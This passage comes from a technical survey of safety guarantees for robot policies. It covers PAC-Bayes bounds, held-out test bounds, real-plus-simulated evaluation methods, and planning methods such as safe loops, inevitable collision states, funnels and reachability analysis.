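When each environment counts as one data point, data are hard to collect, so the usefulness of a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how strong a guarantee it gives from a few hundred or a few thousand environments. Researchers can compare the bound with the true failure rate in simulation, where they can generate enough additional environments to measure that rate almost exactly.

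### The original experiments

Majumdar and colleagues compared bounds with measured failure rates for the simulated ground vehicle with 50 steering policies. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 obstacle fields, optimized a posterior for each sample and calculated an upper bound on its failure rate at 99% confidence. They then tested each posterior in 100,000 new fields, enough to estimate the true failure rate to within about 0.002.

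| Training fields | Guaranteed limit on failure rate | Measured failure rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

Increasing the data from 100 fields to 10,000 lowered the guaranteed limit on the failure rate by 8.2 percentage points, but lowered the measured failure rate by only 0.4 points. The 50 policies differ in only two parameters, so 100 fields were enough to find a good mixture. The other 9,900 fields served almost entirely to tighten the guarantee.

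Each row comes from a single sample, so luck also affects the limits. With 100 fields, the limit could be 0.178 only if the average training cost was below 0.05, less than the true failure rate of 0.087. This is partly because optimization favours policies that did well in those particular fields, and the fields may also have been easy. If the training cost had equalled the true rate, the limit would have been at least 0.236.

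In another version of the experiment, training could adjust ten steering weights freely instead of choosing from a list of 50 policies. With 100 training fields, the vehicle failed in 7.5% of new fields, while the guaranteed limit was 22.4%. The extra freedom improved the driving but weakened the guarantee, because a posterior over ten continuous weights can move much further from its prior than a posterior over 50 policies.

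The grasping experiment used a simulated robot arm, a depth camera and 2,000 training objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. A neural network chose the position and angle of the gripper, and a grasp succeeded if the arm lifted the object more than 2 centimetres. The bound guaranteed success on at least 70.6% of new objects, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 test objects.

Much of that gap probably comes from estimating the posterior's training cost from a finite number of sampled networks. Majumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 networks here, compared with 30,000 for the vehicle. If the estimated training cost was about 0.18, the safety margin for this step raised it to 0.23. With 30,000 networks, the margin would have raised it only to 0.189. The researchers suspected that more samples would improve the bound, though this would take more computation.

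An identical network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on only 78.0% of the test objects. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced overfitting as well as providing a guarantee, although one training run of each network is weak evidence.

The Parrot Swing's guaranteed success rate of 88.6% applies only to simulated fields, and its 20 real flights were too few to confirm that rate for the real drone. To do so with 99% confidence, the team would have needed 39 successful flights in a row, or a longer series with some crashes.

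### Where a better prior comes from

The KL divergence between posterior and prior can easily dominate the bound. With 1,000 environments, a training cost of 0.08 and 99% confidence, the bound on the failure rate is 0.121 if the posterior equals the prior. It rises to 0.205 at a divergence of 50 and to 0.356 at a divergence of 200, and a neural network with thousands of weights can quickly reach a divergence that large. Majumdar and colleagues used simple priors, such as equal weight on every policy, and suggested that better priors were the most promising way to improve their bounds.

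One option is to use some of the data to choose the prior. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly through a tunnel of cylinders. Its network had about 14,000 weights and used a depth image to pick one of 25 short, precomputed manoeuvres, called motion primitives. They used 480 obstacle fields to train a Gaussian distribution over the weights, then drew 50 networks from this distribution and considered only those. Because each of the 50 had equal prior probability, the divergence could not exceed ln 50, or about 3.9, however large the network.

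They also used a third form of the PAC-Bayes bound. If r stands for the sum in brackets divided by 2N, it reads

R(P) ≤ ( √(R̂(P) + r) + √r )²

This form is tighter than the square-root form whenever it gives a limit below 0.25. In the earlier example of one policy with 80 collisions in 1,000 fields, it gives 0.139, compared with 0.130 from the KL inverse and 0.160 from the square-root form.

With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 further obstacle courses, the guaranteed upper bounds on the quadrotor's average cost were 26.0%, 23.0% and 21.6%. The measured cost was about 18.4% each time. The same approach gave similar results for a walking quadruped. The quadrotor's cost was the share of a 12-second flight remaining when it hit something, so a crash in the last second added almost nothing, and these percentages are not collision rates. Veer and Majumdar interpret the 21.6% bound as getting through 78.45%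 of new obstacle courses, but the quadrotor could collide in many more than 21.6% of courses without violating the bound.

Human demonstrations can supply a prior without using up training environments. For *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) had a person spend about an hour showing a simulated robot arm five ways to grip a mug in each of 60 scenes. From these demonstrations they trained a network whose inputs are a depth image and a list of ten random numbers, z. Different values of z lead to different grips along the rim. They froze the network's weights and used PAC-Bayes training to adjust only the distribution of z. The divergence stays small because z has only ten numbers, and shifting all ten means by one prior standard deviation adds 5.

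They also applied the method to pushing boxes and steering a wheeled robot around furniture. The pushing cost depends on how far the box ends up from its target, so "success" in the pushing rows means one minus the average cost.

| Task | Training environments | Success with the prior alone | Guaranteed success | Measured success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
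| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

In every task, the guaranteed success rate is higher than the measured success rate of the policy trained on demonstrations alone, so the second stage of training improved the policy by more than the gap between its guaranteed and measured success. Doubling the number of environments to 2,000 modestly raised the guarantees for the two pushing tasks, to 90.4% and 81.0%.

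The 93.0% guarantee for mugs depends on a questionable use of the i.i.d. condition. Ren and colleagues started from 50 mug shapes, divided them among demonstrations, training and testing, and rescaled each shape many times. The 500 training mugs are therefore variants of fewer than 50 shapes, but the theorem assumes 500 independent draws. Strictly, the guarantee covers only new sizes and positions of the training shapes. The 98.4% success rate on other shapes suggests that this made little difference here, but it could matter for objects that vary more than mugs.

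On a real arm, the mug policy succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts. The policy for the easy pushing task succeeded with 12, 13 and 14 of 15 blocks in three runs, two of them below the guaranteed 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspected imperfect depth images and small errors in the simulated physics. Chance alone could also explain the low results, since a policy with a true success rate of exactly 88.8% would succeed with 12 or fewer of 15 blocks in about 23% of runs.

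A third source of priors is a program that generates artificial environments. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) generated 50 sets of 50 obstacle fields and trained one quadrotor network on each set. These 50 networks were the candidates, and the prior weighted them equally. The researchers used the "real" fields, which were also simulated but came from the distribution of interest, only to choose the posterior and calculate the bound. If the generator is inaccurate, the candidates may be poor and the bound weak, but the bound is still valid.

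Agarwal and colleagues compared the two sources of priors using the same total number of real fields for each. Veer and Majumdar's total includes the 480 fields used for the prior. The table gives average costs, again graded by how far the quadrotor got.

| Real fields | Prior from real fields: limit | Measured | Prior from generated fields: limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 29.8% | 19.7% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
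| 1,480 | 26.0% | 18.3% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 4,480 | 21.5% | 18.4% | 16.8% | 13.9% |

The generated fields lowered the limit mainly by putting better networks on the list. With 980 fields, the limit fell by 8.9 points, of which 5.9 came from a lower true cost and 3.0 from a smaller gap between limit and measurement. With 4,480 fields, the gap was about 3 points for both methods. Both lists contained 50 networks, so the divergence could not exceed 3.9.

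The generator in the table placed 30 obstacles in each field, although the real fields had 23. This setting was the best of the six that Agarwal and colleagues tried, and harder practice fields generally gave stronger bounds. A strict calculation would divide δ among the six settings, which would raise the limit for 980 fields by less than one percentage point.

For mugs, Agarwal and colleagues used hollow cylinders as artificial training objects. With the same 500 mugs as Ren and colleagues, the guaranteed success rate rose from 93.0% to 94.6%. The real arm then succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with ten mugs. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as validating the bound, but even if the 30 attempts were independent, they would show only that the success rate is at least about 80%, at 99% confidence.

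### The case for a held-out test

All these methods require a prior and a robot that draws its policy at random. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed policy may be preferable where safety is critical, but they leave that case to future work. A *held-out test bound* already applies to a fixed policy and needs no prior. To compute it, engineers train a policy by any method on some of their environments, stop changing it, and count its failures in the others.

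If the policy fails k times in n test environments, the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The left-hand side is the probability that a policy with true failure rate p would fail k times or fewer. For any larger p, this probability is less than δ.

Suppose a team has 1,000 environments, trains on 500 and tests on the other 500. At the measured failure rate of 0.088, it can expect 44 failures. For k = 44, n = 500 and δ = 0.01, the solution is p = 0.122, almost the same as the PAC-Bayes limit of 0.121 from all 1,000 environments. The next table repeats the calculation for the other sample sizes. The calculation assumes that training on half as many environments does not change the failure rate, which is reasonable here because the measured rate hardly depended on the amount of data.

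| Environments | PAC-Bayes limit | Test limit after an equal split | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.215 | 4 of 50 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 21 of 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 44 of 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 415 of 5,000 |

The PAC-Bayes bound has a clear advantage only with 100 environments, where the unusually low training cost helped it. A similarly lucky test, with 2 failures in 50, would give a limit of 0.158. Luck also affects the larger tests. With 500 test fields, 38 failures would give a limit of 0.108 and 50 would give 0.136, and these results are only one standard deviation better or worse than expected.

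Testing on more than half of the fields would work better for this vehicle than an equal split. Training on 100 fields was enough to produce a policy with a failure rate of 0.087, so the team could test that policy on the other 900. It could then expect 78 failures and a limit of 0.111, which is better than the PAC-Bayes result.

Testing also gives a stronger guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound in the grasping experiment. The policy failed on 180 of the 1,000 test objects, which supports a guaranteed success rate of 79.0% at 99% confidence, compared with 70.6% from the bound. The comparison somewhat favors testing, because it used those 1,000 objects in addition to the 2,000 used for training. But a team that already plans to test its policy on new objects can get the stronger guarantee from that test without running extra trials.

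The test bound also needs far fewer rollouts. It takes one in each test environment, or 500 in the example. The PAC-Bayes calculation requires running each of the 50 policies in each of the 1,000 fields, or 50,000 rollouts, and a distribution over neural networks needs many more. That many rollouts is rarely a problem in a simulator, but it nearly rules out PAC-Bayes bounds based on real trials. A few hundred real trials may be feasible, and a test bound based on them doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator.

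A PAC-Bayes bound is preferable when environments are scarce and each additional one noticeably improves the policy, since the team can then train on all of them. It is also useful during training, as a penalty against overfitting, and for choosing among many candidates using the same data. If a team tests 20 policies on the same 500 fields and keeps the best, it must use only a twentieth of δ for each policy's test bound, which raises the limit for 44 failures from 0.122 to 0.137. The PAC-Bayes bound needs no such correction because it covers every posterior at once. In most other cases, particularly when the final product is one large network, the held-out test is simpler and about as tight.

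### Testing a fixed policy on a real robot

Policies that learn from human demonstrations often have no simulator at all, because people can give the demonstrations on the robot itself. Researchers then have to judge the policy from real rollouts, commonly fewer than 50. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, worked out how to get the most from so few. (Behaviour cloning is training a policy to copy a person's actions.)

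These bounds require no knowledge of the robot, the network or the training data, but the outcomes must be i.i.d. and the team must fix the number of rollouts in advance. Both conditions are easy to violate. A team that keeps testing until the results look good violates the second. If the light changes at sunset during the tests, the outcomes no longer share one distribution, which violates the first.

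The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly looser than necessary because the number of successes is a whole number, so its actual confidence usually exceeds the stated level. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For a robot with 18 successes in 20 trials, the ordinary bound guarantees a success rate of at least 64.2% at 99% confidence. The randomized bound falls between 64.2% and 71.1%, depending on the number drawn. It is the tightest possible bound of its kind, and a team can use it to calculate the fewest trials needed for a chosen confidence and tightness. However, two laboratories with identical results will report different guarantees.

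When the score is graded, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores instead of its mean. This helps identify a policy that does well on average but occasionally performs very badly.

Many experiments test which of two policies is better, and small samples are even less informative for this purpose. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two success rates, gives a p-value of 0.24. Equally good policies would quite often differ by at least this much. Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting researchers check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference is clear. Their thresholds are set to allow for these repeated checks, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Vincent and colleagues point out that a comparison alone is not enough, because the better of two policies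 may still be poor.

### Adding simulated trials

With real trials alone, the only way to tighten a bound for a given policy is to run more of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use simulated trials to replace some of the real ones. Their method, SureSim, needs a small number n of environments in which the policy runs both on the robot and in a matching simulation, and a larger number N in which it runs only in simulation. If Yᵢ is the real score and fᵢ the simulated score in environment i, the estimate of average real performance is

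(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

The first sum covers the paired trials and the second covers all the simulations. If the simulated scores average 0.70 and the real scores in the paired trials are 0.05 higher on average, the estimate is 0.75. The estimate therefore corrects for a simulator that is consistently too pessimistic. An interval around the estimate has at least the stated confidence for any finite number of trials, provided that all n + N environments are independent draws from the same distribution and scores have known limits.

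The estimate is more precise when the difference between real and simulated scores varies less from one environment to another. If both scores vary equally, even unlimited simulations help only when the scores' correlation exceeds 0.5, because below that the difference varies more than the real score does.

The experiments on a real arm fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues placed various toy kitchen items in front of the robot and used 60 paired trials for each estimate. For the first policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval this narrow without simulation. For π₀, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When the π₀ test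 left out the hardest starting position, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

For π₀, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations, because the 60 paired trials limited how precisely the team could measure the simulator's error. Narrowing it further requires a better simulator or more paired trials.

The experiments also met the method's assumptions only approximately. The theorem requires the simulation-only environments to come from the same distribution as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues had only 120 real objects and took the other virtual objects from a separate library. They removed objects with no real counterpart in category or shape, but the two distributions may still differ. If the library objects are systematically easier or harder, the correction from the paired trials doesn't remove that difference.

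Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the need for pairing by using simulations only to decide how to interpret the real trials. Their method treats each possible value μ of the robot's average score as the subject of a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each real trial. If the trial's score is y, the wealth is multiplied by

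1 + λ(y − μ)

If μ is the true average, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Any value of μ for which the wealth does reach 20 can therefore be rejected at 95% confidence, and the guaranteed interval spans the remaining values.

The simulators' predictions determine the stakes. Suppose they predict a success rate of 90% and the value under test is 50%. Chen and Weng's formula, at its most aggressive setting, gives a stake of λ = 1.6, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Six successes in a row raise the wealth to 34, enough to reject 50%. If the simulators had wrongly predicted 10%, the stake would be −1.6 and each success would reduce the wealth to a fifth. The interval would then stay wide for longer, but its confidence level would still hold. The method can also combine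 many simulators, giving more weight to those that have predicted the real results well.

The real scores must still be i.i.d. and lie within known limits, and each stake must be set before the outcome is known. But the team doesn't have to fix the number of trials in advance. The guarantee holds for all the intervals together, so the team can check the result after every trial and stop once the interval is narrow enough. This removes one of the conditions Vincent and colleagues warn about, though a change in lighting would still invalidate the result.

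Chen and Weng report intervals 51.6% narrower on average than those of earlier methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. An interval's width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a 32% reduction is about what a team would get by doubling the number of real trials. However, the averages combine older and newer methods, so they don't show how much a team would gain over the best alternative. The gain also depends on how well the simulators predict the robot's average score. SureSim can use a simulator with a large but constant error, because the paired trials correct it, while the betting method's stakes would be poor if all its simulators shared that error. SureSim is therefore better when the simulator is consistently wrong but each real trial is easy to reproduce in it. The betting method is better when exact copies are impractical or when the team wants to stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

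## What can be guaranteed if the surroundings always leave an escape?

Testing a policy, with or without simulations, can only put an upper bound on how often it fails. An older idea can sometimes rule out collisions, even in places the robot has never seen. The robot moves forward only while it can still stop or circle in space known to be clear. This guarantee needs no sample of environments and no confidence parameter, but it requires the robot's equations of motion and reliable sensors.

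### A plan that ends in a safe loop

A robot in an unmapped place usually plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again with new sensor readings. Engineers call this *receding-horizon planning*. The danger comes from obstacles just beyond the sensors' range. Schouwenaars, How and Feron (2004), in *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, simulated an aircraft that flies at 2 to 4 metres per second, detects obstacles up to 30 metres away and plans six seconds ahead. Its planner never chose a path through an obstacle it had detected, but the aircraft flew into a dead end too narrow to turn round in and crashed after 17 seconds.

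The remedy was to require every plan to end in a *basis state*, a state or motion that the vehicle can keep up indefinitely without hitting anything. A helicopter can hover, but a plane cannot stop in the air, so its basis state is an obstacle-free circle within the area it can see. With this condition, the simulated aircraft avoided the dead end and reached its goal by another route in 33 seconds, compared with 28 when nothing blocked the direct route.

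The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the aircraft has a plan that ends in a clear loop. One second later it has flown the first step, and the rest of the plan, plus one more second in the loop, is again a full-length plan that ends in a clear loop. So if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The planner may find a better plan, but if it doesn't, or runs out of computing time, the aircraft can carry on with the old one.

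The argument requires that the aircraft start with an acceptable plan and follow its plans exactly, without wind. Most importantly, it requires that space the aircraft has seen to be clear stay clear. If something could move into the loop, the old plan would no longer be a safe fallback.

The surroundings need to contain an escape only at the start, because the planner then keeps the aircraft out of places that have none. The aircraft can stay safe this way and still fail its mission. When Schouwenaars and colleagues made the dead end wide enough for a loop, the aircraft flew in and circled there without getting closer to its goal.

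### How fast can a robot go if it must be able to stop?

For a ground robot, the escape is usually to brake. A robot that travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a needs a clear distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop within the distance it can see:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 5 metres of clear view, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the limit is about 4.1 metres per second. If a corner cuts the view to 1 metre, the limit falls to about 1.6 metres per second. A longer-range sensor that doubles the view to 10 metres raises the limit only to 5.9 metres per second.

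A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall 5 metres ahead has not collided yet, but it will unless it can swerve. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines a state as an inevitable collision state if every sequence of commands the robot could give from then on leads to a collision at some time. Finding one collision-free future of unlimited length is enough to show that a state is safe.

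Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argued that to move safely, a robot must consider its own dynamics, consider the future motion of the objects around it, and look ahead without a time limit. If nothing around it moves, it only needs to look ahead for the time it takes to stop. He found that the navigation methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair each broke at least one of these rules. The robots had still worked in crowds without noticeable collisions, and Fraichard conjectured that this was because people had avoided them.

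Computing the full set of inevitable collision states is difficult. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations are either too cautious or lose the guarantee. A rule that requires a stop or a loop is cautious because it accepts only one kind of safe future. For example, it would keep a plane out of a long corridor that is too narrow to circle in, even if the plane could fly through it safely.

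### Allowing for wind

In wind, an aircraft follows its loop only approximately, so the clear space must include every position it might drift to. Althoff, Althoff and Scherer (2015), in *Online Safety Verification of Trajectories for Unmanned Flight*, calculated such regions for a helicopter before the flight. Starting from a set of possible positions and speeds, they used reachability analysis to calculate every state the helicopter could reach under any wind and sensor error within fixed limits. They continued around the loop until all the states possible at one moment lay inside the set they had already covered. Later laps add no new states, so the finite calculation applies for unlimited time.

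In flight, the computer works out the same kind of region for the next two to four seconds of the intended path. It then shifts and rotates a stored emergency loop so that the loop's starting region contains every state in which the path could end. If both regions lie in known clear space, the helicopter may follow the path.

The simulated helicopter entered the manoeuvre at 50 metres per second and ended in a loop with a radius of 176 metres. Turning needs less room ahead than braking in a straight line, which would have taken 1,250 metres at the helicopter's limit of 1 m/s². The laser sensor on the real helicopter it represented had a range of 800 metres. The computer could check a short path in about 80% of the time it takes to fly it, which is only just fast enough. Calculating a loop took three to five times as long as flying it, so the loop had to be calculated before take-off.

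The wind limit in the simulation was 0.5 metres per second in each direction, which a person would barely feel. A realistic limit would widen the regions and require more clear space. The obstacles did not move, and Althoff and colleagues did not test the method on the real helicopter.

### Funnels and the gaps between obstacles

The funnels of Majumdar and Tedrake are similar regions around a library of short manoeuvres. At time t, a funnel contains the states x for which

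V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t)

where V grows with the distance from the planned path. If V always grows more slowly than ρ at the edge of the funnel, whatever the disturbance within its limits, then no trajectory can cross the edge. When all the functions are polynomials, a computer can prove this inequality by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. To get polynomials, Majumdar and Tedrake replaced the equations of motion with third-degree approximations. They also checked the inequality at only 10 or 15 moments in each manoeuvre, so these funnels are close approximations and not strict proofs about the original equations.

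One manoeuvre can follow another if the first manoeuvre's funnel ends inside the entrance of the second's. When no funnel clears the obstacles, the robot switches to an emergency manoeuvre. Majumdar and Tedrake assume that this manoeuvre is available wherever the robot might need it, whereas the planner by Schouwenaars and colleagues ensures that it is.

For a simulated quadrotor, they replaced that assumption with conditions on the obstacles. Let w be half the width of the widest funnel end, including the drone itself, and let s be the sideways distance between the end points of neighbouring manoeuvres. The gap between two obstacles must then exceed

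2w + s

The extra s is needed because the library has only 21 manoeuvres, and a gap might fall between two of them. Two obstacles can be closer together sideways if one is far enough ahead of the other. Every obstacle must be narrow enough for at least one manoeuvre to avoid it. If all these conditions hold, the quadrotor can fly forever without a collision.

Real forests are unlikely to meet these conditions. Suppose w is 0.5 metres and s is 0.2 metres, so trees must be 1.2 metres apart sideways or, say, 2.5 metres apart in the direction of flight. If 500 trees stand at random in a hectare, about 150 pairs will break this rule. Majumdar and Tedrake acknowledged that such assumptions may not hold in a forest. They suggested drawing random forests from a probabilistic model and adding a funnel to the library whenever no existing one fits. This is close to learning from a sample of environments.

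Their hardware tests used a 77-gram plane with a wingspan of 44 centimetres. In the first test, the plane flew one manoeuvre 30 times from different starting states and stayed inside the funnel every time. They had calculated this funnel without allowing for disturbances, so the result mainly shows that their model of the plane was accurate. Statistically, 30 successes in 30 flights support a success rate of at least 86% at 99% confidence.

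In the second test, the plane had 40 manoeuvres to choose from and learned the positions of the obstacles only after launch. It crossed 14 of 15 courses made of poles and a hoop. On the other course it clipped a pole during an aggressive manoeuvre that pushed its control surfaces to their limits. Majumdar and Tedrake had left those limits out of the funnel calculations to save computing time, so the flight broke a condition of the guarantee. They also repeated a few launches in which the planner found no suitable funnel, usually because the launch had gone wrong, and switched off the propeller. The plane chose only one funnel per flight, so the test didn't show that funnels can be chained safely.

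About 35% of the gaps between obstacles on these courses were narrower than the plane's wingspan. A rule that a funnel must fit through every gap would have excluded such courses, but the plane needed only one clear funnel to get across. A condition on the whole environment can therefore be far more restrictive than checking the path the robot is about to take.

### What moving obstacles do to the argument

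A pedestrian can step into space that was clear a second ago, which removes the premise behind the induction. Stopping may not help either, because the pedestrian may keep coming. Fraichard calculated that a robot facing an object that approaches at speed u must brake and then reverse until it is backing away at the same speed. Apart from the reaction time, this takes a distance of

(v + u)²/2a

Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, considered robots that cannot see everything around them. To be safe, such a robot must assume that someone could be at any point on the edge of its view, ready to move in any direction. If people move at up to 1.5 metres per second and the robot sees 5 metres in every direction, the area that is certain to be clear shrinks to nothing in 3.3 seconds, so no plan can guarantee safety forever under these assumptions.

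Bouraine and colleagues therefore settled for *passive motion safety*, meaning that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. To guarantee this, the robot needs to look ahead only for as long as it takes to brake. The table extends the stopping example to a person who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, and gives the robot's highest permissible speed in metres per second.

| Clear view | Nothing moves | Robot at rest before the person reaches it | Robot backs away in time |
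|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last column also assumes that the space behind the robot stays clear while the person keeps walking. Passive safety suits slow ground robots but is no use for planes.

A guarantee can also depend on predictions of what others will do. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) guarantees that a robot responds correctly to the predictions it receives, and includes a fail-safe manoeuvre in every plan. It treats making correct predictions as a separate problem.

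Recent planners require only a limit on how fast obstacles move. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) divides a drone's plan into short pieces. For each piece, it widens every moving obstacle by the distance the obstacle could have covered by the end of that piece. If obstacles move at up to 1 metre per second and the plan has six half-second pieces, the margin for motion grows from 0.5 metres in the first piece to 3 metres in the last. Some earlier planners applied the largest margin throughout, which ruled out many usable paths. Of the 18 earlier drone planners in the paper's comparison, only three guarantee safety at every moment of a plan, and two of those assume that obstacles don't move.

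SANDO's guarantee lasts only until the end of the current plan, and it holds only if obstacle sizes and tracking errors stay within set limits. Kondo and colleagues describe ensuring that another safe plan will exist afterwards as an open problem. If the drone finds none, it finishes the old plan and then hovers, where an obstacle could still hit it. Their drone made twelve safe flights among moving obstacles. By the same calculation as for the funnel, that record alone would support a success rate of only 68%.

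*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with obstacles hidden behind corners. Its program takes commands from any planner and changes them as little as safety allows. It simulates an emergency manoeuvre from the robot's current state and checks that the robot would stay outside every area a hidden vehicle could reach at its top speed. The manoeuvre must also end in a set of states that the robot can remain in safely under the same emergency controller. The paper proves that a safe command then always exists until the next sensor update, after which the robot's state must pass the check again. In hardware tests, the program intervened before the hidden obstacle came into view.

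### Are the conditions too restrictive?

Majumdar and colleagues objected that requiring an emergency manoeuvre can lead to "extremely conservative behavior". At the blind corner, for example, the robot must slow to 1.6 metres per second whether or not anything is behind it. A statistical guarantee can take into account that most corners are clear. If one corner in 200 hides an obstacle, a policy that takes every corner at 4 metres per second will crash at no more than 0.5% of them, and with enough data a generalization bound could certify a crash rate close to that. Such a rate may be acceptable for a 75-gram drone but not for a car.

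Some of the caution comes from the calculations rather than the manoeuvre. Schouwenaars and colleagues checked eight points on each loop and proposed widening the obstacles to cover the arcs between the points. At 4 metres per second, their formula gives a margin of about 2.5 metres. Checking sixteen points would reduce it to 1.2 metres but require more computing.

Real surroundings rarely meet conditions on obstacle spacing, as the forest example shows, but this is much less of a problem for planners that check for an escape as they go. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) introduced a fast check of this kind in *gatekeeper*, for robots among moving obstacles. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) applies it to unmapped places. The program joins the first part of the intended path to a backup path, and accepts the combination only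 if it stays in space known to be safe and ends in a safe set. It chooses the acceptable combination that follows the intended path for longest. If there are none, the robot keeps to the last one it accepted. Pek and Althoff ran a similar check, which works on paths from any planner, in real time on a BMW 7 Series.

A check during operation can establish that an escape exists, given the sensor readings and the limits the engineers chose. It cannot show that the sensors missed nothing or that no cyclist will exceed the assumed top speed. Majumdar and Tedrake's program tests whether the plane has left its funnel, which would reveal a disturbance beyond the assumed limits, but by then the guarantee no longer holds.

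The objection largely holds for grasping. Althoff and colleagues state that their method also applies to robot arms. An arm can usually avoid a collision by stopping, but avoiding a collision does not ensure that it picks up a mug.

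## What can be guaranteed if the dynamics and disturbances are known?

A robot arm that stops, or a plane that circles, relies on one manoeuvre that engineers prepared in advance. Engineers can prove more if they have equations for the robot's motion and a description of what can disturb it. They can calculate how much room a controller needs, find every state from which a collision is still avoidable, or correct a policy's commands many times a second. A proof about such a correction holds for any policy, even a large neural network, but it depends on how accurate the equations and the description of disturbances are.

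### Disturbances as a set or as a distribution

*Robust control* aims to withstand every disturbance in a bounded set. Suppose a wheeled robot follows a line down a corridor. At each step its controller halves the sideways error e, while bumps and wheel slip add a new error w:

eₜ₊₁ = 0.5eₜ + wₜ

If w never exceeds 0.1 metres in either direction and the robot starts on the line, e never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which sums to 0.2 metres. A planner that leaves 0.2 metres between the robot's sides and the walls therefore rules out a collision for every pattern of bumps.

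*Chance-constrained control* replaces the set with a probability distribution and allows a small probability of failure. Suppose w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, independently at each step. In the long run, e has a standard deviation of 0.058 metres, so it is within 0.15 metres with 99% probability. This margin is smaller than the robust one, but the 99% applies only to a single moment. For 99% over a run of 50 steps, the simplest method divides the permitted 1% equally among the steps, which increases the margin to 0.21 metres. That is slightly more than the robust margin because the normal distribution allows disturbances above 0.1 metres, which the bounded set excludes.

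The robust proof, like FaSTrack's guarantee, fails if a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. The chance-constrained margin depends just as much on the assumed distribution. If the true standard deviation is 0.07 metres, the robot leaves the 0.15-metre margin 6.6% of the time instead of 1%.

Engineers can estimate such limits and distributions by measuring the robot's motion, a process called system identification. Majumdar and colleagues accept this for the robot's dynamics and sensors, but consider it unrealistic for its surroundings. A single number can describe a bump, but describing a room requires the shape and position of every piece of furniture. Any set of rooms large enough to include the next room the robot will enter will probably also include some where furniture blocks every route, so no policy can reach the goal in all of them. A distribution over rooms would have to specify,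 for example, how often two chairs stand too close together for the robot to pass. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* about the smallest gap between obstacles in a home and the range of winds a drone will meet.

Reachability analysis and barrier functions partly avoid this problem because the robot can sense obstacles as it moves and the worst-case reasoning covers only the robot's own motion.

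### A game between the controller and the disturbance

FaSTrack's margin around a planned path comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game between two players. One chooses the robot's commands and tries to avoid failure, while the other chooses the disturbance and tries to cause it. When the problem is keeping two aircraft at least five miles apart, the second aircraft is the disturbance.

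At every moment, the disturbance player knows the command the controller has just chosen, but not the ones that will follow. Real wind doesn't respond to commands, but one of the possible wind patterns will happen to match the most harmful response, so a controller that wins this game is safe in all of them.

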